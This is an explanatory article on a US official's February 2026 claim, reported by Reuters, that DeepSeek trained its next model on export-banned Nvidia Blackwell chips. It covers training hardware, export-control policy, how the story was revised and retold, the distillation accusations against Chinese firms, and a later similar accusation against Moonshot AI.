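# What a US official alleged about DeepSeek's training on Nvidia Blackwell chips in February 2026

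## What are DeepSeek, Blackwell chips and the US export ban?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company. Blackwell is a generation of AI chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and US rules bar their export to China. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told the news agency Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) does not name the official. The model was presumably V4, which DeepSeek released two months later.

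### DeepSeek and its published weights

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023 with the fund's money. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 rivalled some of the best American models, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia lost more than a sixth of its market value on 27 January. R1 also added to concern in Washington that China could catch up in AI despite the restrictions on its chip supply.

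Unlike most leading American companies, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, which are the numbers a trained model uses to calculate its answers. Anyone can download the weights, examine them or run the model on their own machines. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the sharing site Hugging Face by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But DeepSeek can publish a model's weights without saying which chips it used to train the model, and most of what outsiders know about its hardware comes from what it has chosen to put in its papers.

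### What training involves

Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer first gives them random values. The model then reads text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Software compares the predictions with the real text, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The process repeats with new text. V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later built R1 on, has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). After this stage, shorter rounds of training teach the model to answer questions in a way people find useful.

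Nearly all of this is arithmetic on large grids of numbers, and AI chips (also known as GPUs) do many of those calculations at once. Even so, the main training run for V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 300 years on a single chip. A single chip also has too little memory. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper describing an older DeepSeek system, says that early large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 occupy close to a terabyte of memory. Each chip in that system had 40 gigabytes, so it would have taken about 25 of them just to hold such a model.

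Developers therefore connect hundreds or thousands of chips into a cluster and split the work among them. They may give each chip a few of the model's layers, or give several groups of chips identical copies of the model and different text to process. In practice, they combine these methods. The chips must constantly exchange results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another chip's results, so the speed of the links between chips can matter as much as the speed of the chips.

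### The chips DeepSeek had disclosed

DeepSeek's older system contained 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which are two generations behind Blackwell. Its engineers designed it in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of such chips. They trained V3 on a newer cluster of 2,048 H800s, in a main run of just under two months. The H800 belongs to Hopper, the Nvidia generation between the A100's and Blackwell. DeepSeek calculated its much-quoted cost of $5.576 million for V3 by multiplying the hours those chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The figure covers only the final run, not the earlier research and failed experiments, so it gives little indication of what the company had spent on hardware.

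R1 needed comparatively little additional training, taking 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to a Reuters report that CTV News carried in September 2025. DeepSeek had also used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model. Reuters described this as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, although An and colleagues had written about its 10,000 A100s a year earlier.

Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers after Washington banned sales of the faster H100 to China in October 2022, and it slowed the links between chips to stay within the rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, gives the reduction as 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and describes how the company's engineers worked around it. V3 consists largely of "experts", blocks of weights, only a few of which handle any given token. The engineers sent each token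 to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines, which cut traffic over the slower network between machines. They also set aside part of each chip's processing capacity to manage communication. Their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

American officials doubted that this was all DeepSeek had. In June 2025 they told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The February 2026 claim was similar but concerned a newer generation of chip, Blackwell. None of DeepSeek's papers on V3 or R1 reports training on Blackwell chips.

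### What Blackwell offers over Hopper

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. The main data-centre versions are the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. The GB versions combine Blackwell chips with a general-purpose Nvidia processor. Nvidia says a Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Tom's Hardware puts the figure at 80 billion for the H100 and H200, the most powerful Hopper chips. Nvidia reaches the higher count by joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as its manufacturing process allows, so closely that software treats them as one chip.

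The headline speeds are 20 petaflops for a B200 and 4 for an H100 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), but they are not directly comparable. The B200 reaches 20 on 4-bit numbers, a coarse format that Hopper chips do not support, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers. At the same precision, the B200 is about two and a half times as fast. That fits Nvidia's claim at the launch, reported by Computing, of twice the power for training models and five times the performance when a finished model answers queries.

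The links between chips may matter more to a company in DeepSeek's position. Nvidia sells Blackwell in racks of 72 chips that connect at full speed and behave much like one enormous chip, while the usual Hopper machine connects eight. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could run on such a rack. On their existing type of network, the time chips spent passing data to one another limited the model to about 67 tokens a second for each user. With a rack of GB200s, the theoretical limit rose to about 1,200. The calculation concerned running a model rather than training one. It shows that DeepSeek's engineers had studied Blackwell closely by May 2025 and knew how much faster it could run their model, but it is not evidence that they had any Blackwell chips.

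### Why Washington restricts the chips, and why Nvidia wants to sell

Export controls are US rules on which goods may go to which countries and users without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Advanced AI models have military as well as commercial uses, training them takes large numbers of advanced chips, and an American company designs the best of these chips. The government hopes that withholding them will keep China's models and armed forces behind. Supporters of strict controls add that nobody can be sure a chip sold for commercial work will be used only for that.

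Nvidia's interest in the ban is partly financial. After the US extended the ban to the H800 in 2023, the company sold China a weaker Hopper chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter before the new requirement, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed.

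Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, also argue that selling American chips in China removes the incentive for Huawei and other Chinese firms to build their own. Oelofse (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* that Huang had called the export controls "a failure", saying that Chinese companies were turning to domestic technology.

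Both camps want American firms to stay ahead, and they disagree mostly about whether Huawei would slow down if its customers could buy from Nvidia. That is hard to test, because Beijing has its own reasons for wanting a domestic chip industry and might well pursue one either way. It is easier to tell whether the controls have had any effect, since DeepSeek's own engineers wrote that the rules limited the size of their cluster. They still used that cluster to train a model comparable to the leading American ones, so the controls evidently did not stop DeepSeek from competing.

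### What the United States allowed on 23 February 2026

By then the government had changed its mind several times about Hopper chips and at least once about Blackwell. In August 2025 it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but H20 revenue under those licences came to only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report of February 2026. That same month in 2025, President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down Blackwell. He had dropped the idea by early November, and said of the most advanced chips in a CBS interview that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", according to MyJoyOnline. A few days earlier, when asked whether Nvidia meant to sell Blackwells in China, Huang had answered "I hope so someday", according to Fortune (2025).

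On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the best chip of the Hopper generation, to "approved customers" in China, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in a report cited by WDEZ that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. DW quoted Trump as saying that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not "part of this deal".

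The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule in January. Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse any licence to send such chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, but kept it for more powerful chips, including the Blackwell data-centre chips.

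Under the new route, Nvidia had to show that exports would not delay any American customer's order, and it could ship to China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they left the country. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, including anyone who used the chips over a network, to keep out prohibited users.

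These terms delayed sales. At the start of February, sales were still awaiting a national security review, and Chinese companies were not placing orders until they knew the conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. The government was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). During February the government granted Nvidia a licence for small amounts of H200s, but the company had earned nothing from it when it filed its annual report later that month. At about the same time, David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that as far as he knew "none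 have been sold", as Newswav's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* reported. So when the official spoke to Reuters, no Chinese company had yet managed to buy an H200, though sales were allowed in principle, and none had a realistic prospect of a licence for a Blackwell.

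## What exactly did the official tell Reuters?

Reuters published the official's remarks on Monday 23 February 2026 and had revised the story at least twice by the following morning. A second story on 25 February, mostly about another matter, included one more claim from the official. Both stories paraphrased almost everything the official said. The only statement they quoted directly was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", which describes US policy rather than DeepSeek's actions, though they also put the word "distillation" in quotation marks. Readers can therefore judge how sure the official was only from the reporters' verbs and qualifiers, which changed from one version to the next.

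### The claims of 23 February

The official said that DeepSeek's latest model "was trained" on Blackwell chips. Reuters reported this central claim without a qualifier, though it used "likely" and "believes" for other claims. Presumably the official was surer of this point than of the rest.

Even so, the claim is imprecise in some ways. Developers run many experiments before training a model and then train it in stages, so DeepSeek might have done all of this work on Blackwells, or only some of it and the rest on older chips. Reuters did not say which Blackwell chips DeepSeek had used or name the model, which it described only as due "as soon as next week". It is unclear whether that date came from the official. DeepSeek did not release V4 until April.

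Reuters reported that DeepSeek's conduct "could represent" a violation of US export controls. In an early version of the story, carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the official stressed that DeepSeek's possession of the chips could be a violation. Reuters later cut that passage and kept "could represent" only in its opening sentence, where the judgement could be the official's or the reporters'. The cut removed the reference to possession, which was at least Reuters's paraphrase of what the official said. That detail is useful because a company can also use chips without possessing them, by renting them over a network from a data centre abroad.

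The official said the chips were "likely" in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official used "likely" only for the location, so was apparently certain that DeepSeek had used Blackwells but less certain where it kept them. This is slightly odd but possible, since an employee, for example, might reveal which chips a company uses without revealing where they are.

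The official also said the US "believes" DeepSeek "will remove" technical indicators that might reveal its use of American AI chips. Reuters did not explain what the indicators were. The claim covered American AI chips in general, not just Blackwells. DeepSeek had openly said it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, so hiding every sign of American hardware would have been a change from its usual practice.

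Finally, the official said the new model "likely relied on" the distillation of models from leading American companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This accusation is separate from the one about chips, since DeepSeek could have distilled American models without using Blackwells, or the reverse. The official declined to say how the government knew about the Blackwells or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

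### How Reuters revised the story

Reuters was not quite right to describe the news as "not previously reported". In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwells. Reuters used the phrase in the version that Deccan Herald carried and kept it in a later version, published by Arab News, that reworded the sentence about Inner Mongolia and added a quotation from a former White House official.

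Reuters corrected this in the fullest version, which Kenya's Citizen Digital and Pakistan's ARY News carried on 24 February. Reuters replaced "not previously reported" with "U.S. government confirmation of DeepSeek obtaining the chips, first reported by Reuters". In a new closing paragraph, the agency credited The Information with the earlier report and described its own news as the government's confirmation that DeepSeek had used the chips for this purpose at its Inner Mongolia facility.

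"Confirmation" is a strong word for what one unnamed official told Reuters. No agency had publicly backed the claim, and the Commerce Department had not replied. The official had said only that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia, as Reuters reported earlier in the same story, but the closing paragraph drops "likely". It would be more accurate to say that the official agreed with The Information's central claim. How much that adds depends on whether the official knew it independently, since The Information's report had been public for more than two months.

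The revisions also added references to smuggling. In the fullest version, the former White House official refers to "smuggled Blackwells", and Reuters cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek smuggled chips into China. The US official did not say how the chips got there, though a hurried reader could easily take the smuggling claim as part of the official's account.

### The second story, on 25 February

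The second story was about who got to test V4 before its release. AI developers usually give chipmakers an early copy of a major model so they can adjust their software to run it efficiently. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had not given one to Nvidia or its American rival AMD, but had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. The Standard, in Hong Kong, and BusinessWorld, in the Philippines, carried the story.

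Further down, Reuters returned to the official's claims and worded several of them differently.

| Subject | First version, 23 February | Fullest version, 24 February | Second story, 25 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "was trained" on Blackwell | "was trained" on Blackwell | "was trained" on Blackwell |
| Legality | "could represent" a violation | "could represent" a violation | "appears to violate" the controls |
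| Location | "likely part of a cluster" in Inner Mongolia | "likely clustered" in Inner Mongolia | "a cluster in mainland China" |
| Signs of American chips | DeepSeek "would remove" them, the US believed | DeepSeek "will remove" them, the US believes | DeepSeek "may seek to remove" them |
| Huawei | No claim | No claim | DeepSeek "plans to publicly claim" it trained on Huawei chips |
| Distillation | "likely relied on" it | "likely relied on" it | No claim |

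The legal wording became firmer and the prediction about technical indicators became weaker, but Reuters reported no new facts that would explain either change. The first story came from Washington and the second from San Francisco and Singapore, so different reporters may have summarised the same remarks in their own words. It would therefore be unwise to read much into "appears to violate" or to assume that the official had become less confident about the indicators.

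The official also made a new claim, that DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips. Reuters did not say whether the official had told it this on the Monday or in a later conversation. This accusation is more serious than the earlier one about removing traces of hardware, because crediting Huawei for a model trained on Nvidia chips would be a lie rather than an omission. It is also easier to check, because DeepSeek would have to make the statement in a paper, an announcement or an interview.

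Huawei's early access to V4 is not evidence for or against the official's account. Early access helps a chipmaker run a finished model well, and a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's. Reuters did not learn why DeepSeek had left out Nvidia and AMD. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the decision was probably part of a wider effort by the Chinese government to disadvantage American hardware and models in China. DeepSeek could have gone along with such an effort whatever chips it had used for training.

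The second story also links the official's claims to V4 by name. On 23 February, Reuters had referred only to DeepSeek's "latest AI model". Two days later, it repeated the claim in an article about V4, the next major model DeepSeek was expected to release.

### What distillation is

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, defines distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced model, the "teacher", to improve a less advanced one, the "student". Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. Reuters described distillation as having an older and more powerful model "evaluate the quality of the answers coming out of a newer model", which is grading and not how distillation usually works.

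In the usual form, the developer sends the teacher a large number of questions or tasks and saves its answers. The student then trains on those answers much as it would on any other text. The developer doesn't send the student's output to the teacher. The teacher has to be better than the student at whatever the developer wants the student to learn, but it doesn't have to be older.

Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech. Toner explains that developers of language models now often use it to produce training data, because good data is valuable and a strong model can generate a lot of it automatically. The practice is often legitimate. For example, Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash, and academic researchers often distil commercial models. American companies object when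 a competitor uses their services to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid. Toner calls this a contractual violation, which is different from a breach of export controls.

Reuters's description does fit one technique that DeepSeek has allegedly used. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can have a stronger model do the scoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists this among the ways DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model. But the post defines distillation as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs, and scoring is only one of the uses it lists.

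### What OpenAI and Anthropic had alleged

OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek of distillation that month. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China alleging "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid the requests' origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. Anthropic published its accusation on 23 February, the day the official spoke to Reuters. It said DeepSeek had conducted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. The prompts included reasoning problems, grading tasks and requests to write out the thinking behind a finished answer step by step. Others asked for answers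 to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic described. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. News reports that gave only the total could make DeepSeek's share seem much larger.

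It is unclear how much 150,000 exchanges could have helped DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, which would be a lot, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used to train V3. They could still be valuable in later, shorter rounds of training, when developers use much less data and choose it more carefully. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected on its own service. It did not link DeepSeek's exchanges to a particular model, though it said MiniMax had been training an unreleased one. Anthropic's figures therefore make the official's claim about distillation more plausible, but they do not show that V4 "relied on" distillation. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers were keeping up, and that public information did not make clear how much it was helping them.

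The official may not have had any separate evidence on this point. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) appeared at 1 p.m. Washington time on 23 February, and even the first version of Reuters's story mentions Anthropic's allegations. By the time Reuters published, anyone following the news could have made the same claim about those two companies. But the official also named Google and xAI. Mahmood wrote in testimony for a House committee that both have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, but neither Toner nor Mahmood says that Google or xAI had accused DeepSeek in particular.

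People worried about distillation disagree about how it relates to chips. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats distillation as a way around the export controls, because a company that can learn from American models needs less hardware of its own. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. Both could be partly right. In either case, evidence that DeepSeek distilled Claude is not evidence that it had Blackwells.

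### The first responses

Nvidia declined to comment on the official's claim, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not reply to Reuters. In December, Nvidia had responded to The Information's report by dismissing talk of smuggling as "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied but did not address whether DeepSeek had any Blackwell chips. It objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to the "expansive use of export controls", among other things.

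Reuters tried again at the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 24 February, asking whether the official's account was accurate and whether Chinese firms had any way to use Blackwells without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," and added that China had already made clear its position on American chip exports. The exchange is in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). Mao gave much the same answer when the news agency AFP asked about Anthropic's accusations.

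Nobody Reuters approached confirmed or denied the claim. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence either way, because the company also didn't reply to Reuters for the 25 February story, which was mainly about which chipmakers had received V4 early, a much less damaging subject.

### How other outlets changed the claims

Many websites rewrote the story without doing their own reporting, and some did it well. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* credited Reuters, kept the official's uncertainty about the location, and wrote that DeepSeek was expected to remove "technical fingerprints" of American chips. The word "fingerprints" does not appear in any of Reuters's versions.

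Others changed the prediction about technical indicators into a claim about the past. Sana Khan, in *China's DeepSeek Trains AI on U.S. Nvidia Chip Despite Export Ban*, wrote that DeepSeek "may have removed" them. According to Particle's *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the official said that DeepSeek had "likely removed" them. The change matters because the official predicted something that outsiders could look for when the model came out. If DeepSeek had already removed the indicators, their absence would seem to support the official, even though a model trained without Blackwell chips would lack them too.

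Khan also wrote that the indicators could reveal "the chips' origin", whereas Reuters had written of signs that DeepSeek had used American chips. Tech Digest's *U.S. Probes DeepSeek Over Alleged Use of Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* and MEXC's *U.S. officials target DeepSeek for training new AI model* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, made the same change. The new wording might make a reader picture someone scraping serial numbers off the hardware, but the signs Reuters described could just as well be in the model or the documents published with it.

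Several outlets made the source sound more authoritative. MEXC's article changed the one official to "U.S. officials", and later to "he", although Reuters had not given the official's gender. Brandsit's *DeepSeek has broken the embargo* referred to "US government findings", as if there had been a formal inquiry, and Tech Digest's headline announced a US probe, which Reuters had not reported. *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026), which republished Reuters's early text, added an introduction saying that the allegation, if true, would indicate "a clear violation", whereas Reuters had written only that it "could represent" one.

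Other outlets also changed the responses to the allegation. MEXC's article said the Chinese embassy had rejected the accusation, though the embassy had not quite done so. Months later, Forkast wrote that DeepSeek "has denied the allegations", but Reuters had reported only that the company did not respond. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, the official said that DeepSeek had trained "DeepSeek-V4" on Nvidia's best chips. Reuters never attributed that name to the official, but this smaller change is easier to defend because Reuters' second story made the inference natural.

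The worst retelling, *DeepSeek Reportedly Trains Next-Gen Model on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), dated 24 February, contains quotations that appear in none of Reuters's versions. In it, the official says of DeepSeek, "They are scrubbing the digital fingerprints," and adds that the "compute signatures we are seeing" match Blackwell and not the older H800 or H20. The second quotation is almost certainly invented, because it would have explained how the government knew about the chips, and Reuters reported that the official refused to say. Anyone who believed it would think that American agencies had identified the chips by measuring DeepSeek's computing, but the official offered Reuters no technical evidence.

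## What did the official not say, and how far can the claim be trusted without it?

The official declined to tell Reuters how the US government knew about the chips, how DeepSeek had obtained them, or whether the news would affect the decision on letting DeepSeek buy H200s. Other basic facts, such as the number of chips, do not appear in Reuters's stories, and it is unclear whether anyone asked about them. The claim was credible when Reuters published it, but outsiders had no way to check it.

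### What the official declined to discuss

In the early Reuters text that Deccan Herald carried, the official "did not provide information" on how DeepSeek got the chips. In the fullest version, the official "declined to say", which suggests that a reporter had asked directly. Either way, the official may not have known. Someone who had read only a summary of an intelligence report might know that DeepSeek had Blackwells without knowing who had supplied them.

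The refusal to discuss H200s is less surprising, since the official may have had no authority to announce licensing decisions. But an answer would have given readers some idea of how seriously the government took the claim, because a government that was sure DeepSeek had illegally obtained Blackwells would presumably hesitate to let it buy the next best chip.

### What the stories leave out

Reuters did not report how many Blackwells DeepSeek had, when they arrived or when the training took place. It named no supplier or middleman, cited no document and did not report a formal finding by any agency that DeepSeek had the chips. These gaps differ from the refusals because the reporters may not have asked, the official may not have known, or an editor may have cut the answer.

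The official's most important omission is probably the number of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so training its successor on Blackwells would probably have taken at least many hundreds of them. A few dozen would have been enough only for experiments. The official's word "trained" implies a large cluster, but readers have to infer this and cannot tell whether the official had a figure in mind.

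Reuters also did not say which department the official worked for or why it granted anonymity. An official who works on export enforcement would be better placed to know about DeepSeek's chips than one who works on trade talks, and "senior Trump administration official" could describe either.

### Why a government might keep its evidence secret

Governments often have good reasons to announce a conclusion without the evidence. If an employee of DeepSeek or a supplier told the United States about the chips, publishing the details could help the Chinese authorities find that person. If an American agency intercepted messages, revealing that could lead DeepSeek to change how it communicates. A company or a foreign government might also have shared information on condition that the United States keep it secret.

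A criminal investigation is another reason for silence, since suspects who hear of one can flee or destroy records. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment that accused employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga described the case in a letter (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). The accused had allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then put the labels on dummies to fool auditors. Defendants can contest details like these in court, but the official gave none about DeepSeek.

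Secrecy explains some of the omissions better than others. By speaking to Reuters, the official had already let DeepSeek know that Washington suspected it of keeping Blackwells in Inner Mongolia. Giving a rough number of chips, or the year they arrived, would have revealed little more, unless very few people knew those facts.

### Was it a "confirmation"?

Reuters's word "confirmation" fits only if the official knew about the Blackwells from somewhere other than The Information's report of December 2025.

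The allegation was already familiar in Washington by February. On 12 December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that news from two days earlier had "revealed" that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips. An official who had seen that letter or read the news could have come to believe the claim without any secret intelligence. The official may equally have seen intelligence that settled the matter. Readers cannot tell which, because the official would not say how the government knew.

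In a made-up example, a news outlet looks into 200 rumours about smuggled chips, of which 100 are true and 100 are false. It publishes 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. A reader who sees one of those 80 stories should think it 75% likely to be true.

Now suppose that an official investigates each story independently and is as reliable as the outlet, backing 60% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones. The official then backs 36 true stories and 4 false ones, so a story with the official's backing is 90% likely to be true. But if the official repeats whatever the outlet published, the official backs all 80 stories, and each is still 75% likely to be true. If the official checks half the stories and repeats the other half, the figure is 80%. That is closer to 75% than to 90% because the official repeated most of the backed stories without checking them.

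The numbers are only illustrative, and they may understate how strongly a real official's agreement supports the claim, since the official could have stayed silent if classified information contradicted the press report. Still, agreement is strong evidence only if the official had independent knowledge, and calling it "confirmation" assumes that the official did.

Cotton and Huizenga's letter and the Reuters story count as one source for the official's claim, because the letter cites only Reuters for it. Cotton and Huizenga listed the claim among their evidence of chip smuggling. Two items later, they quoted David Peters, the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, as saying that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on". Peters was answering a question in which Huizenga had raised the Reuters story. His answer is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it gives no further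 support to the claim about DeepSeek.

### The State Department official's accusation in June 2025

Eight months before the Blackwell claim, Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* (2025) reported a different kind of accusation from another unnamed source. It described the source as a senior State Department official who wanted anonymity "in order to speak about U.S. government information". In February, readers learned neither the official's department nor the reason for anonymity.

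The State Department official said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The company had allegedly provided technology services to military research institutions and shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations. The procurement claim would be the easiest of these to check, but Reuters could not independently verify it.

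The same official also alleged that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, and was trying to use American chips remotely in data centres there. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and gave no details of the shell companies. The refusal is a little puzzling, since Nvidia could not legally sell H100s to China. One possible explanation is that "access" included renting chips abroad, which was often legal.

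Nvidia directly denied the claim, saying its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. But Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer and may know much more about its first buyers than about later ones. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s procured after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of a rival AI company had suggested. Reuters could not establish the number. The sources' account supported part of the official's, assuming they knew this independently.

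No public proof of the shell companies followed. But two people cited in Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) said that a committee of officials from several departments approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025. Foreign organisations on this US list need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The Commerce Department had not published the listing by June 2026. Other sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

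The approval suggests that officials in several departments took some of the concerns about DeepSeek seriously. It does not support the Blackwell claim, because the committee acted before the official spoke in February and Reuters did not report the committee's reasons. DeepSeek's absence from the list also does not show that the government doubted the accusations, since it was holding back listings for more than 100 other companies.

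### The accusation against Moonshot in July 2026

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation under his own name against the Beijing company Moonshot AI. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3, which Moonshot had released the week before.

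He described the alleged method in some detail, saying Moonshot had built an internal platform that could "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026).

Kratsios stated flatly that Moonshot had acquired and used the chips but wrote only that it had "likely" done so to train its models, whereas the official in February had been sure about the training and less sure about the location. Kratsios also named a product and a foreign country, which gave journalists and the Thai authorities somewhere to start looking. He made the claim under his own name, so people would know whom to hold responsible if it turned out to be wrong.

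But he published no more evidence than the official had. His quoted remarks include no server count, dates or supplier names. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios "did not present evidence" that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then became the second named official to make the accusation, calling the alleged distillation a "heist", but there is no sign that he had a separate source.

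Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically in a post that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a reasonable objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, but it is weaker if Moonshot used Fable only in a late, short round of training, and it has no bearing on the chips. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a repost of Stan's article. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China rejected the US accusations and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently.

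That same week, a BIS spokesperson said the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, and an administration official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary (The Information, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, 2026). Kratsios had therefore presented as fact something that the responsible agency was still investigating. The official who made the DeepSeek claim may have done the same, although BIS did not publicly announce an investigation at the time.

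### Did any named official repeat or withdraw the claim?

There is no sign that any named official did either, though one may have done so in a closed briefing or a little-noticed interview. Reuters cited the official again in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), still anonymously and without new evidence.

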